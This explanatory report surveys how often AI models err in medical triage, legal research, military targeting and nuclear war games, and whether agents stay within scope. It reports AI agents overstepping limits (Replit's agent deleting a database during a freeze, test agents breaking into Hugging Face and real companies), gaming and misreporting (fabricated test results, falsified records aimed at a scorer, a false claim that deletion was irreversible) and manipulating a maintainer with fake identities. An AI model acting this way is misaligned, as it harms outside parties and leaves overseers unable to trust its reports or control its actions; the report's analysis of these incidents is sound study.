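Wu and colleagues warn that their figures describe a selected set of cases and are not rates of harm to patients. A patient is harmed only if the doctor follows the bad advice and nobody corrects it in time.

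### Missed emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that gives health advice to the public. That month, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judged the urgency of patients' cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and presented each in 16 ways, varying details such as the patient's race and whether someone had played down the symptoms. In the most widely reported result, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

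ChatGPT Health told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to hospital at once, in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about two illnesses. It did so in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In an additional test, it sent patients to hospital in all 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, which brings the failure rate across all six illnesses down to 17%. Neither rate is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because six illnesses are a very small sample.

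ChatGPT Health also made the opposite error, telling 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. Doctors set the test's correct answers, so there is no separate human error rate to compare these figures with.

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The prompts required a one-letter answer from A to D and ruled out clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the basic version of each description.

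| Format | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer in the model's own words | 50% |

In every failure in the last row, the model had advised same-day care. The scale had no level between "go to the ER now" and "within 24-48 hours", so the graders chose the less urgent one. Whether such advice is a dangerous error depends on how quickly the patient can see a doctor.

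The format doesn't explain every failure, though. With the original prompt, the six models failed only on a description of an asthma attack without any measurements, which they got wrong in eight of 12 attempts. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in one asthma case and still advised waiting. The weakness with asthma therefore looks real, but these tests can't show how often it would affect patients.

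### Comparisons with clinicians

Models also matched or outperformed physicians in eight studies collected in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*. The table gives results from three of these studies.

| Task | Cases | Model | Model's score | Physicians' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing real emergency patients at triage | 76 | OpenAI o1 | 67.1% | 55.3% |
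| Diagnosing patients in a simulated emergency department | 311 | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Requesting the relevant procedures in the same simulation | 311 | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 53.5% | 38.3% |
| Making an appropriate plan at a first visit, with actors as patients | 100 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, adapted for medicine | 95% | 72% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. In the first row, the difference is nine patients. In the third row, doctors left things out more often than the model did. But the conditions often favoured the models, which received written information and didn't have to examine anyone. The doctors who spoke to actors had to use an unfamiliar text chat.

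Wu and colleagues also had ten internists, who could use reference works but not AI, answer 30 of the original cases. On safety, the best model scored about ten percentage points higher than the internists, and the weakest models about 19 points lower. In the 2026 version, 101 doctors wrote plans with and without AI, and access to GPT-5.4 improved their scores. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, they would have scored higher than both their own plans and the model's, so the doctors and GPT-5.4 made partly different mistakes. However, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows that doctors can't accept everything a model suggests.

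The strongest evidence from ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In a later trial, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients, according to ReachMD, a medical education site. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, which was not a statistically significant difference.

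The trial found better decisions but no measurable benefit to patients. It could have missed a modest benefit, because most patients in primary care recover anyway and detecting one would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates, a reference service for doctors. A small increase in harm is hard to rule out for the same reason.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

An ordinary accuracy score gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Some newer tests record the two separately because they have very different consequences for someone relying on the model.

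In September 2025 OpenAI published how often two of its models answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions with short answers. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model would rank first on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

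The testing company Artificial Analysis deducts a point for each wrong answer on its AA-Omniscience test and gives zero for abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro led when Google released it in November 2025, answering a little over half the questions correctly. On the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of abstaining. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so about half the time. The questions are obscure, so these rates are much higher than a user would see on everyday ones.

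*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the guessing in two stages. In the first, a model learns to imitate text. If it cannot distinguish true statements from plausible false ones, it will produce some of both. A stranger's birthday is an example, because no general pattern reveals it and the training text may mention it only once. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), derived a minimum rate for such errors that holds even under ideal conditions.

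Developers then refine the model and judge it by tests, most of which reward guessing. Suppose the model has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns zero, so it always pays to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score from guessing is then

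p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and with a threshold of 99% it costs 99. They want to change the scoring of the established benchmarks instead of adding more tests for false statements, since developers compete mainly on the established ones.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes it to training on human ratings, because people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. The proposal works only if a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful, and agents in the Princeton tests were often poor at this. Abstaining isn't always safe either, since an adviser that never recommended anything did worse than every model in the NOHARM benchmark. The right threshold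 therefore depends on the consequences of not answering.

### Invented cases in legal research

In 2023 a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Companies that sell legal research software then connected language models to databases of real cases. In 2024 Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested several of these products on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI research tool on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a database. Connecting a model to real sources helped, but it also made some errors harder to notice, because a citation to a real case looks sound even when the case doesn't support the point.

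Newer products have done better in comparisons with lawyers. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported overall scores of 74% to 78% for ChatGPT and three legal research tools, compared with 69% for lawyers on the same questions. However, when lawyers get a question wrong, they have usually misread or missed a case and very seldom invented one.

### Replit's deleted database

Average scores are a poor guide to rare, severe errors. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database of business contacts even though he had ordered a freeze on changes, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) and other reports. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with the agent before ordering the freeze. The AI Incident Database entry adds that the agent reportedly made up test results and data.

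The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's instructions described how to restore an earlier version, including its database. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, although an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent.

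The damage was limited only because the data could be restored. A company without a backup would have lost its data permanently from the same command, and Lemkin could have too if he had believed the agent's false claim and given up.

Nine days of useful work had told Lemkin almost nothing about this risk, because a rare error can stay hidden for hundreds of sessions.

### Why the rates don't carry over

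Error rates depend on the mix of cases. ChatGPT Health's rate could change a lot with a different mix, since it underestimated the asthma attack in 88% of answers and the stroke in none. The NOHARM cases are mostly puzzling but not urgent, and Wu and colleagues say their results may not apply to hospital wards or simple visits.

Studies also define errors differently. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models that are now out of date gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patients' questions. "Unsafe" in that study and "severe" in NOHARM are different standards, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

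A model's score on one test only loosely predicts its score on another. In the first version of NOHARM, the highest correlation between models' safety scores and their results on a general benchmark was 0.64. That benchmark therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in safety scores, even though both tests used written questions. The link is likely to be weaker still for a job such as running a power grid, where a model must act on live measurements and one mistake can lead to another.

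A model can also make fewer errors than people but do more harm. Suppose doctors make ten errors per 1,000 patients, one of them fatal, while a model makes five, three of them fatal. The model has half the error rate but causes three times as many deaths. A single flaw is also more likely to cause errors at many clinics, because they may use the same model, whereas doctors' errors vary more from person to person.

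Hospitals have also had a long time to learn how doctors fail, and they use checklists and second signatures to guard against those failures. They have much less experience with models, which can fail in ways no one would think to check. For example, ChatGPT Health is meant to show a crisis helpline when a user is at high risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a scenario in which a patient had thought of a method, and the helpline appeared in all 16 versions. When they added laboratory results and vital signs to the scenario, it appeared in none of them.

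## How do frontier models perform in tests of military tasks?

Armed forces publish very little about how often their AI systems are wrong. In June 2025 the US Air Force held a four-day simulated battle in which software developed under the Pentagon's Maven Smart System recommended targets. Observers compared the recommendations with the judgement of experienced service members. *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (Fletcher, 2025) reports the official finding that human intuition and experience were "complementary" to the machine's output. That finding doesn't show how often either was wrong. Most published figures come from a testing company, an AI developer and several research groups.

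### A school beside a military compound

The best known of these tests is Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published on 17 November 2026. Vals gave 14 models from eight developers three kinds of task. In one, the models marked military targets in drone images, most of them computer-generated, of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. In another, a long simulated drone survey, they reported whether people were visible, and simulated strikes followed the positive reports. In the third, they marked military targets in real satellite images of Minab, in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military compound. Vals did not ask the models to decide on strikes, because models usually refuse to do so.

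The satellite images, from 2024 and 2025, show a wall between the school and the compound, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Vals counted the school as marked if a model drew a box over the building or placed a point inside its outline. Each model had 32 trials. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them and OpenAI's models in none, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. A US strike had hit the same school in February 2026, but the test doesn't show whether any of these models played a part in the strike.

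The 95% confidence interval for 22 out of 32 is about 51% to 82%. It reflects only chance variation between repeated answers about this one site. A school that shares a wall with a military compound is probably harder to classify than most schools, so the result can't be used to estimate how often Opus 5.5 would mark schools elsewhere.

OpenAI's zero should be interpreted just as carefully. By the rule of three, a model that never marks the school in 32 trials could still mark it up to about 9% of the time. A model also scores zero if it declines to mark anything, whether or not it can recognise a school. In the drone images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in only 6% of its responses and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report. When Vals presented the satellite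 task differently, some answers changed sharply. Three OpenAI models marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials, and Opus 5.5 marked it in 23. Refusals therefore probably explain much of OpenAI's original zero.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to the satellite images, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. The rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. These figures mainly show how readily each model did the task. They aren't error rates, because a model that marked only the military compound next to the school would have answered correctly. Vals links the change in Claude to a new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how the model should behave. The timing fits, but Anthropic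 will have changed much else between the two models.

In the drone images, Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79%. Those figures count correctly marked tanks and soldiers as well as mistakes. In frames that Vals released, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in a single scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. The published examples don't show how often such errors happen.

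The battlefield survey mostly tested whether a model would refuse to continue. When asked "Are people visible?", a model that sees well and answers honestly will cause more simulated strikes than one that sees badly. After each strike, Vals showed the model an image of the aftermath, and most models carried on after seeing casualties. In one case, Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. It refused to continue after the simulated strikes on them, and wrote that it was "troubled that I didn't stop sooner".

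Vals says it did not test how accurately the models choose targets, whether their choices would comply with the laws of war, or how they would perform within the American military's own procedures. To find a false-positive rate, it would have needed many sites with agreed answers, a realistic mix of targets and non-targets, and a count of the real targets each model missed. It would also have needed trained analysts to mark the same images for comparison. Vals tested commercial models, while the Pentagon has access to some versions made for government use.

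Anthropic told reporters that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules, that the results were not acceptable, and that it was already building more safeguards. It also said the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models, suspends accounts that break its rules and is developing further safeguards. Google said its models were not designed for these purposes. Anthropic's distinction is fair, since Vals left out the legal checks and human oversight that surround a real strike. But recognising what is in an image is an early step in choosing a target, and later checks would have to catch any errors made there.

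General-purpose models are currently too slow, and need too much computing power, to pick targets aboard a drone in real time. Vals sees a more immediate risk that someone will use them to label large amounts of combat video as training data for targeting systems, according to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*. If a frontier model labelled ambulances as targets, a small vision model trained on those labels could learn to do the same. The frontier model's refusal to choose targets in battle would not prevent this, because it would have labelled the data months earlier.

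### Finding places and writing drone software

Anthropic's own tests measure accuracy as well as compliance. In September its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). In one test, models had to work out where 6,000 photographs from Flickr were taken, without search tools or location data.

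| Model | Median error | Photos placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

No people attempted the same photos, so for a human comparison Anthropic used results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level images. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, about four times that of Mythos Preview, even though they could look and move around the scene while the models had a single still picture. But the Flickr photos were more varied than street scenes, and GeoGuessr players aren't trained intelligence analysts. The comparison makes it likely that the best models are very good at locating photos, but not that they beat the best human analysts.

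Whether 37 km is accurate enough depends on the use. That could be close enough to show an investigator which city to search. But a circle with a radius of 37 km covers about 4,300 square kilometres, and Mythos Preview placed more than three-quarters of the photos over 1 km from the right spot. Models with similar median errors can also differ in ways that matter to a targeter. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km.

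Some errors came from the kind of shortcut that also misleads models in medical tests. When shown a pub in Cape Town called the Stag's Head, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were distracted by a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, Opus 5 answered Melbourne, and Mythos 5 correctly answered Cape Town.

Anthropic also asked models to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their old posts. The best model's median error was about 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. At least one of six models placed 135 users within 1 km, but Anthropic attributes 23 of those mostly to luck. This best-of-six result, like pass@k, suits a question about privacy because a stalker needs only one success, but it doesn't show how often any one model was right.

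A separate set of tests measured whether models could write software that steers a simulated drone into a vehicle. In each trial, the model writes a program to fly the drone, is given the result of each launch and revises the program, with 12 launches in total. The best model, Opus 5, wrote programs that hit a parked, conspicuous vehicle in 80% of launches, a moving one in 47% and a low-contrast one in 8%. When the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys, every model's programs almost always failed. Across all nine settings, Opus 5's programs hit the target in 20% of 540 launches, Mythos Preview's in 13% and Kimi K3's in under 2%.

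The success rate fell most under the conditions that an enemy would try to create. The individual percentages are uncertain, because each setting had only 60 launches in five trials, and the launches within a trial were not independent, since each program was a revision of the one before. The 80% hit rate against a parked vehicle also includes early failures, so a finished program might do better.

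Anthropic regards these results as "a floor rather than a ceiling", because the models worked without internet access or a human partner, and with few launches. This is persuasive as a claim about what the models could help somebody build, since a person with more time and help should get at least as far. But the results don't show that a real drone would hit at least 80% of parked vehicles. The simulated images were much simpler than real ones, which made some of the work easier, and Anthropic itself says that nothing substitutes for testing in hardware.

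### Planning from orders and maps

Planning a military operation means combining orders, maps and reports that may run to hundreds of pages. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with more than 100 expert-written questions about a scenario that armed forces use for training. Some questions need a single fact from a map, while others require combining an order, a map and data on unit positions. A few describe missions that cannot succeed, to test whether the model detects this.

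The researchers tested four models on 60 of the questions. GPT-4o answered 58.3% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 26.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.7%. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, came first largely because the researchers limited each model to ten steps per question to save money, and counted a question as wrong if the model ran out. Sonnet 4.5 often used its steps to describe what it intended to do, and got none of the 20 hardest questions right. A higher limit might have reversed the order, so the scores are poor evidence of how well these models can plan.

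GPT-4o answered 75% of the hardest questions correctly but only 40% of the easiest. According to Palnitkar and colleagues, a model could hardly answer the hard questions without opening the files, but might try to answer the easy ones from general knowledge. Each level had only 20 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the explanation is right, a staff officer who carefully checked the answers to hard questions and trusted the answers to easy ones would be checking the ones less likely to be wrong.

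The study has no officers' scores to compare with the models' scores, and it doesn't measure whether a model would give the same answer twice. The paper names different sets of models in different places, which suggests its results are preliminary. All four models in the results are well behind those of late 2026.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Experts can mark the answers to most questions about a military plan, but they usually can't mark a choice between backing down and escalating. Researchers have mainly studied such choices by looking at how models behave in war games and how that compares with people's behaviour.

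*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had models run invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a two-move war game between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest.

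In Lamparth's study, the simulated players' aggressiveness also depended on whether the model wrote out a discussion between them or simply stated what the team would do. The models could not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and personal preferences. The study's wording is that the models "can be" much more aggressive than the experts, though later papers sometimes omit this qualification. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

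In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model led a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
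|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last column resulted from Payne's rules, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when losing.

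GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with and without a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons when leading one of its six sides and lost every game against a rival model. With a deadline, it used them when leading each of its eight sides and won three-quarters of its games against rivals. In one of these games, it showed restraint for most of 18 turns and then launched its nuclear campaign on turn 19. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened.

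A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the change in behaviour. Either way, the model's restraint in the open-ended games was a poor guide to its behaviour under time pressure, and a small change in a crisis could create that pressure.

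Twenty-one games are too few to measure whether a model would make the same choice again in the same crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking eight models every question five times. The researchers, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios on escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In a crisis, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

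Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every question would give that answer in all five runs 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Most single answers may therefore match the model's usual choice, but an adviser who asked only once could not tell which ones did.

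Jensen and colleagues kept the built-in randomness in the models' answers and shuffled the options between runs. Turning the randomness off would probably have raised agreement between runs, but it would have hidden cases where a model was nearly split between options, without resolving them. Agreement also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

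The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than alarming wording did. Averaged over the models, the rate of recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons was about 10% when they advised the United States and 31% when they advised North Korea. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be sound strategy, since their nuclear doctrines differ. Models advising China, for example, often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The language of the prompt may also matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

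GPT-5.2 had seemingly contradictory results in the two 2026 studies. It used nuclear weapons on nine of 14 sides in Payne's games, while every model in the CSIS benchmark recommended their use in under 2% of answers. Part of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts games and the CSIS figure counts answers. At 2% per turn, a player would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 27% of games of average length (just under 16 turns), which is still far below nine in 14. Payne's games also gave models more reason to escalate, because they had an opponent, could see themselves losing and could choose among many kinds of nuclear action.

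War games may be a poor guide to how models would act in real decisions, because nobody dies in a game, the rules reward winning, and models have learned from a great deal of fiction and strategic theory about nuclear war. People also take risks in war games that they would not take in office. The CSIS benchmark has a different weakness, because it offers a fixed list of answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. In those cases, they usually proposed a mixture of the listed options or attached conditions to one. Neither study let models ask for more information, as real advisers can.

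The objection is a strong one against reading these rates as forecasts. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is far more likely to draft an assessment than to order a launch. But the inconsistency is a problem even if a model only gives advice. If the same question about the same imaginary crisis gets a nuclear answer one time and a non-nuclear answer the next, the artificial setting can't explain the change, because it was there both times. Nobody knows how often human experts would contradict themselves. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and some of their scenarios may be so finely balanced that a careful expert would also waver.

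### A narrow success with radar images

Models can look much more reliable on a narrow task with a fixed list of right answers. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) trained a small, freely available text-and-image model to identify 11 types of object in radar images, including tanks, armoured vehicles, a lorry, a bulldozer and a simple test object. Such images are grainy and distorted, and the researchers say a human analyst may need months of training and years of practice to read them well. Their best version got 98.16% of 2,778 test images right, making about 51 errors.

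The researchers picked that version by its score on the test images, which tends to overstate its accuracy. Five versions saved during the same training run scored between 92.6% and 98.2%, with an average of 95.8%. In a second experiment, they trained the model three times to produce short descriptions, and it averaged 97.7%. Accuracy in the high nineties therefore looks repeatable on this data, though Ramirez and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to new data.

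The test was also much easier than identifying targets on a battlefield. The military collected the images in 1995 and 1996, and for each type the training and test images show the same individual object from radar angles only two degrees apart. Every image has one of the 11 types in the middle, so the model never had to find a vehicle in a landscape or decide that a civilian lorry was none of the 11. The 98% result therefore does not show how many false alarms the model would raise over a town.

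Even within these limits, the last version of the model saved in the first experiment sometimes named vehicles that don't exist, such as a "D-72", apparently by mixing up names it had learned. Most of the confusion was between two armoured vehicles whose images the researchers had prepared with a different program from the rest. They suspect the model had learned to recognise traces left by that program, much as the pneumonia network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from.

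The training that made the model accurate also made it less flexible. A general-purpose model can normally answer questions about a picture, and this one had learned descriptions that included whether each vehicle had wheels or tracks. But when the researchers asked "Is this vehicle wheeled or tracked?", it nearly always repeated one of its stock descriptions.

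## Do AI agents stay within their instructions?

The radar model made mistakes in doing its job, but an agent can also do its job well in a way that nobody authorised. Suppose a staff officer asks an agent where an allied convoy is, and the agent breaks into the ally's network and copies the answer. This would count as a success in an accuracy score, although the officer would never have approved it. The action was out of scope, meaning that the agent's instructions and permissions did not allow it. An action can be out of scope without damaging anything. For example, AI agents committed a violation in 2026 just by opening non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

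Agents go out of scope for different reasons, which need different remedies. An agent may misread a boundary, for example by mistaking a real company for the fictional one it is supposed to attack. Clearer instructions should help with this. Testers may also set up a test wrongly, so that an agent they believe is sealed off can reach the internet. They can fix this without changing the model. An agent may also understand a boundary and cross it anyway to reach its goal. This case is the most worrying for a buyer, because better instructions may not prevent it. Several of the 2026 incidents had more than one of these causes.

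### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 700 agents joined the attack, which reached private databases and code.

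OpenAI had told each of these agents to solve its task by a specified route and said that any other route would count as a failure. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined the attack because they expected it to help the group cheat on the tests and because they were inclined to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack took part.

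The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve by the permitted route. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

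Wijk and colleagues also found falsified entries in at least 96 of the agents' records, about 7% of those they studied. All the cases they found were small trials, aimed at the scorer, not at people. But testers rely on such records to find out what an agent did.

The incident doesn't give a failure rate for any product. OpenAI says the models ran with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public, for about 5%. The investigators studied agents that had used the message board, so their sample can't show how a typical agent behaves. They had six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack.

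OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Its technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and later compromising a shared system, which led to an outage in early July. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the weakness and restarted on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

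### Anthropic's four incidents

The break-in led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had entered the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models were supposed to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Nobody had told them which systems they could attack.

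Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names matched, then copied user data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

In July Anthropic called this mainly an operational failure, saying the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it revised that judgement, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now also blamed two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursued the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible,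 but faulty test software kept it running, and it broke into another organisation's systems.

The new judgement rests partly on replays, in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original record, sometimes after changing what it had seen. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If that is the correct number, the true rate after the operator's instruction could still be as high as about 6%.

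When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of its answers. When they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. It therefore seems to have assumed it had permission without checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a description of the environment turns out to be false, the agent has no rule to follow.

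Mythos 5 is the more troubling case. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet were real, then gave reasons to dismiss that possibility. In replays with stronger hints that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

The research model, Anthropic's newest, had stopped without prompting, but when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic took some encouragement from the original decision in July, but now says it may have been luck.

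Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it thinks one training decision contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which was given impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its staff found it much more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how often a model would go out of scope if it had the chance, because Anthropic chose runs where internet access was possible, not only those where it had confirmed access. A lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence that none occurred. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

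### The British tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs (8%).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
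| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

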